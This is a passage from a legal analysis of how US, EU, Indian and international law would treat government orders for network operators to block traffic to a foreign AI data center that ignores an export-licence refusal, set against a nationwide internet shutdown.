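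The government is more likely to lose in court if a blocking order also blocks many unrelated sites. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal judge struck down a Pennsylvania law that required ISPs to block child abuse images. The ISPs had targeted fewer than 400 websites but made more than a million unrelated ones unreachable, mostly because they shared IP addresses with the targeted sites. The law failed even though its purpose was very important, so the decision is a serious obstacle to blocking a cloud provider's shared addresses.

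The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure, known as due process, before the government takes someone's property. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company should have had notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it when the president ordered the company to give up wind farms in Oregon. A live hearing isn't always required. China Telecom lost its appeal against the FCC's revocation of its authorization to provide US telecom services, even though the agency had decided the matter on written submissions. A foreign data center with no property in the United States may have no due process claim, but American network operators and customers would have one.

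### European law and the ban on RT

European ISPs still have a duty to carry traffic, but American ISPs no longer have one at the federal level. The EU's open internet regulation of 2015 forbids access providers to block or slow particular services, with three exceptions. One lets them block a service when EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, requires them to, including under an order from a court or a competent authority. The block may last only as long as necessary. This exception protects an ISP that obeys a valid order, but it doesn't give anyone the power to issue one. The regulation also doesn't restrict backbone operators that sell transit only to other networks.

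Similarly, under the Digital Services Act of 2022, a company that merely transmits other people's information isn't liable for it if the company doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the contents. Courts and authorities can still order the company to stop an infringement if national law gives them that power, but they can't impose a general duty to monitor traffic. If an online service keeps breaking the Act itself, a court can also restrict access to it for four weeks at a time. The breach must cause serious harm and involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Renting chips without an export licence would rarely meet that condition.

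The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's courts. This power doesn't extend to ordering ISPs to block the model or ordering a data center to stop training one.

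Sanctions are the EU's most direct way to involve ISPs. On 1 March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned the broadcasting of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The regulation listed ISPs among the companies that may not help transmit the outlets' content. The Council needs unanimity for sanctions of this kind, and those affected can ask the EU's General Court to annul them.

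RT France challenged the ban in the EU's General Court and lost in July 2022. The court agreed that the ban restricted freedom of expression but found that it had a clear legal basis and legitimate aims. These were to protect public order and security in the EU and to put pressure on Russia to end the war. The court found that milder measures, such as warning labels or a ban on selected programmes, wouldn't have worked as well. It also considered it important that the ban was temporary and reversible, and that RT France could still do other work in the EU, such as research and interviews. It ruled that the Council didn't have to hear the company first because the situation was very urgent.

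The case shows that EU courts will accept an order requiring ISPs to block a named organisation throughout the EU. But it concerned war propaganda from state-controlled broadcasters. To use the same power against an AI data center, the Council would have to show that the data center contributes to a comparable threat. A commercial customer's failure to get an American licence would be weak evidence of that.

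European ISPs applied the ban unevenly, probably in part because the Council had listed the outlets by name and left others to work out their domains. An order against a data center could avoid that problem by listing its addresses. Norway, where the Glomfjord chips are, isn't an EU member but usually adopts EU sanctions. It chose not to copy the media ban, so the EU couldn't assume it would join an order against a data center.

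### India's suspension rules

Under Indian rules that took effect in November 2024, the home secretary of the national government or of a state can suspend telecommunications in a chosen area because of a public emergency or for public safety. The home secretary must publish the order, give reasons and define the area, and the suspension can last at most 15 days. If the home secretary is unavailable, a lower-ranking official can issue the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours.

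A committee of senior civil servants reviews each order within five days, so nobody outside the government checks the decision unless someone goes to court. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), which concerned the long shutdown in Kashmir, India's Supreme Court held that the government may not suspend the internet indefinitely and must show that each suspension is proportionate. The court told the authorities to review their orders but didn't restore the connection. Officials can issue a new order when the old one expires, which weakens the 15-day limit.

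India's shutdown rules would be poorly suited to cutting off a single data center, because they are designed to suspend service for everyone in an area. A separate law, section 69A of the Information Technology Act, lets the government block particular services. The government used it in June 2020 to ban TikTok and 58 other apps with links to China, citing national security. That ban is closer to an order against one foreign data center than anything India has done under its shutdown rules.

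### International law

Telecommunications treaties do little to stop a state from cutting connections. The main one is the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Article 34 lets a member state cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws. Article 35 lets it suspend all international service, or only certain routes or kinds of traffic, including traffic in transit. If it does so, it must immediately notify the other members through the ITU's secretary-general. Both a block on one data center and a national shutdown could satisfy these articles.

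Human rights treaties set a stricter test. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information across borders. A government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only when necessary for a purpose such as national security or public order. The restriction must also be proportionate, so the government must choose the least intrusive measure that would work. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 2011 that restrictions on websites should generally target specific content, and that blanket bans on particular sites and systems violate the treaty.

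The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar test to overblocking. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites, a service for hosting web pages, because of one page. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), a publisher's site became inaccessible because it shared an IP address with a site the authorities wanted to block. The European court found that both blocks violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Norway is also bound by the convention, so a Norwegian order that covered an innocent customer's address could face the same objection.

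International law also limits where a government may act. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission. A government can order operators in its own territory to stop carrying a foreign site's traffic, even though this has effects abroad. Sending agents to cut the site's cable would clearly break the rule. It is less certain that remotely disabling the site's routers would always break it, because governments disagree about how sovereignty applies to cyber operations.

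The host country might still complain of illegal interference in its affairs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice decided that a trade embargo didn't violate the rule against such interference. Refusing to carry one company's packets puts less pressure on a country than an embargo does, so the complaint would probably fail unless the government had promised in another treaty to provide the service.

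### A data center that ignores a licence refusal

Suppose a data center outside the United States has 3,000 B200s. It rents 2,700 of them, about eight times the US threshold for computing power, to a Chinese company and the other 300 to an American university. The Bureau of Industry and Security refuses a licence, but the data center's operator carries on. The US government then orders backbone operators in the United States to drop all packets to and from the site's addresses.

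Sanctions are the best existing option. After declaring a suitable emergency, the President could have the Treasury freeze the American assets of the site's operator and forbid Americans to do business with it. American networks would then have to stop selling transit to the site, and American companies would have to stop maintaining its software. The government could use section 606 only if the President proclaimed a threat of war, and a dispute over a chip licence is a weak basis for that. The FCC's proposals wouldn't help because the operator isn't on the Covered List.

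The order in this example goes further. Most of the packets will reach the data center through a foreign network, so the American operator carrying them has no contract with the data center. The government would have to argue that carrying a packet is a transaction with the data center. It would then have to deal with the exemptions, since some packets would contain private messages or published research. A court that followed the 2020 TikTok decisions might well uphold the ban on contracts but strike down the filter.

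The university would have the best First Amendment claim, because the order cuts its researchers off from their own work. The government could answer that the order is unrelated to what the researchers say, and that they can rent chips elsewhere. The government would probably win if the addresses belonged only to the data center and the university had time to retrieve its files. If thousands of unrelated websites shared the addresses, *Pappert* would favour the university.

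Fair procedure would be easier to arrange. The government could give the network operators and the university its reasons, hear their objections quickly and set a date for reviewing the order. In an urgent case, it could do this just after the block began. Under international law, the government would be giving orders only to companies on its own territory, and would have to notify the ITU's members if it suspended part of its international service.

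An EU country could give the same order under a national law that met the EU's standards, and the open internet regulation would then protect the access providers that obeyed. A court might also order the block, as Brazil's Supreme Court did in 2024 when it had ISPs block the social network X. But X had millions of Brazilian users and had defied the court's rulings. An American agency's refusal doesn't bind the data center under European law, so a European judge might ask why European operators should enforce it.

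A nationwide shutdown would be much harder to justify legally, except under the ITU's rules:

| | Dropping one site's traffic | Shutting down the national internet |
|---|---|---|
| Existing US authority | Sanctions cover contracts with the site; doubtful for other traffic | Section 606, after a proclaimed state or threat of war |
| First Amendment | Probably lawful if nobody else uses the addresses | Very hard to defend, because it silences everyone |
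| Compensation in the US | Little, since companies that obey sanctions are protected from lawsuits | Owed if the government takes over equipment; disputed if it only closes it |
| EU law | National law, or sanctions like those on RT | No general EU power; national emergency law, subject to fundamental rights |
| India | Section 69A has blocked foreign services | The suspension rules allow it area by area, for 15 days at a time |
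| ITU Constitution | Allowed | Allowed, with immediate notice to other members |
| Human rights treaties | Possible if necessary and narrow | Almost impossible to justify while narrower measures would work |

The shutdown would fail the necessity test in this example because the government already knows the site's addresses. The legal case for it would be much stronger only in an emergency where nobody could tell where the danger was coming from.

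Congress could remove most of the doubt about the narrower order by passing a law in advance that allows it. One possible model is the TikTok law, which specified which companies it covered, gave them time to comply, and sent any challenge directly to one appeals court. A similar law on data centers could require proof that the operator had ignored a licence refusal, limit the block to addresses that only the operator uses, and make the block expire unless a judge renewed it. The government would still have to be willing to enforce the law. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok law in 2025, after the Supreme Court had upheld it.
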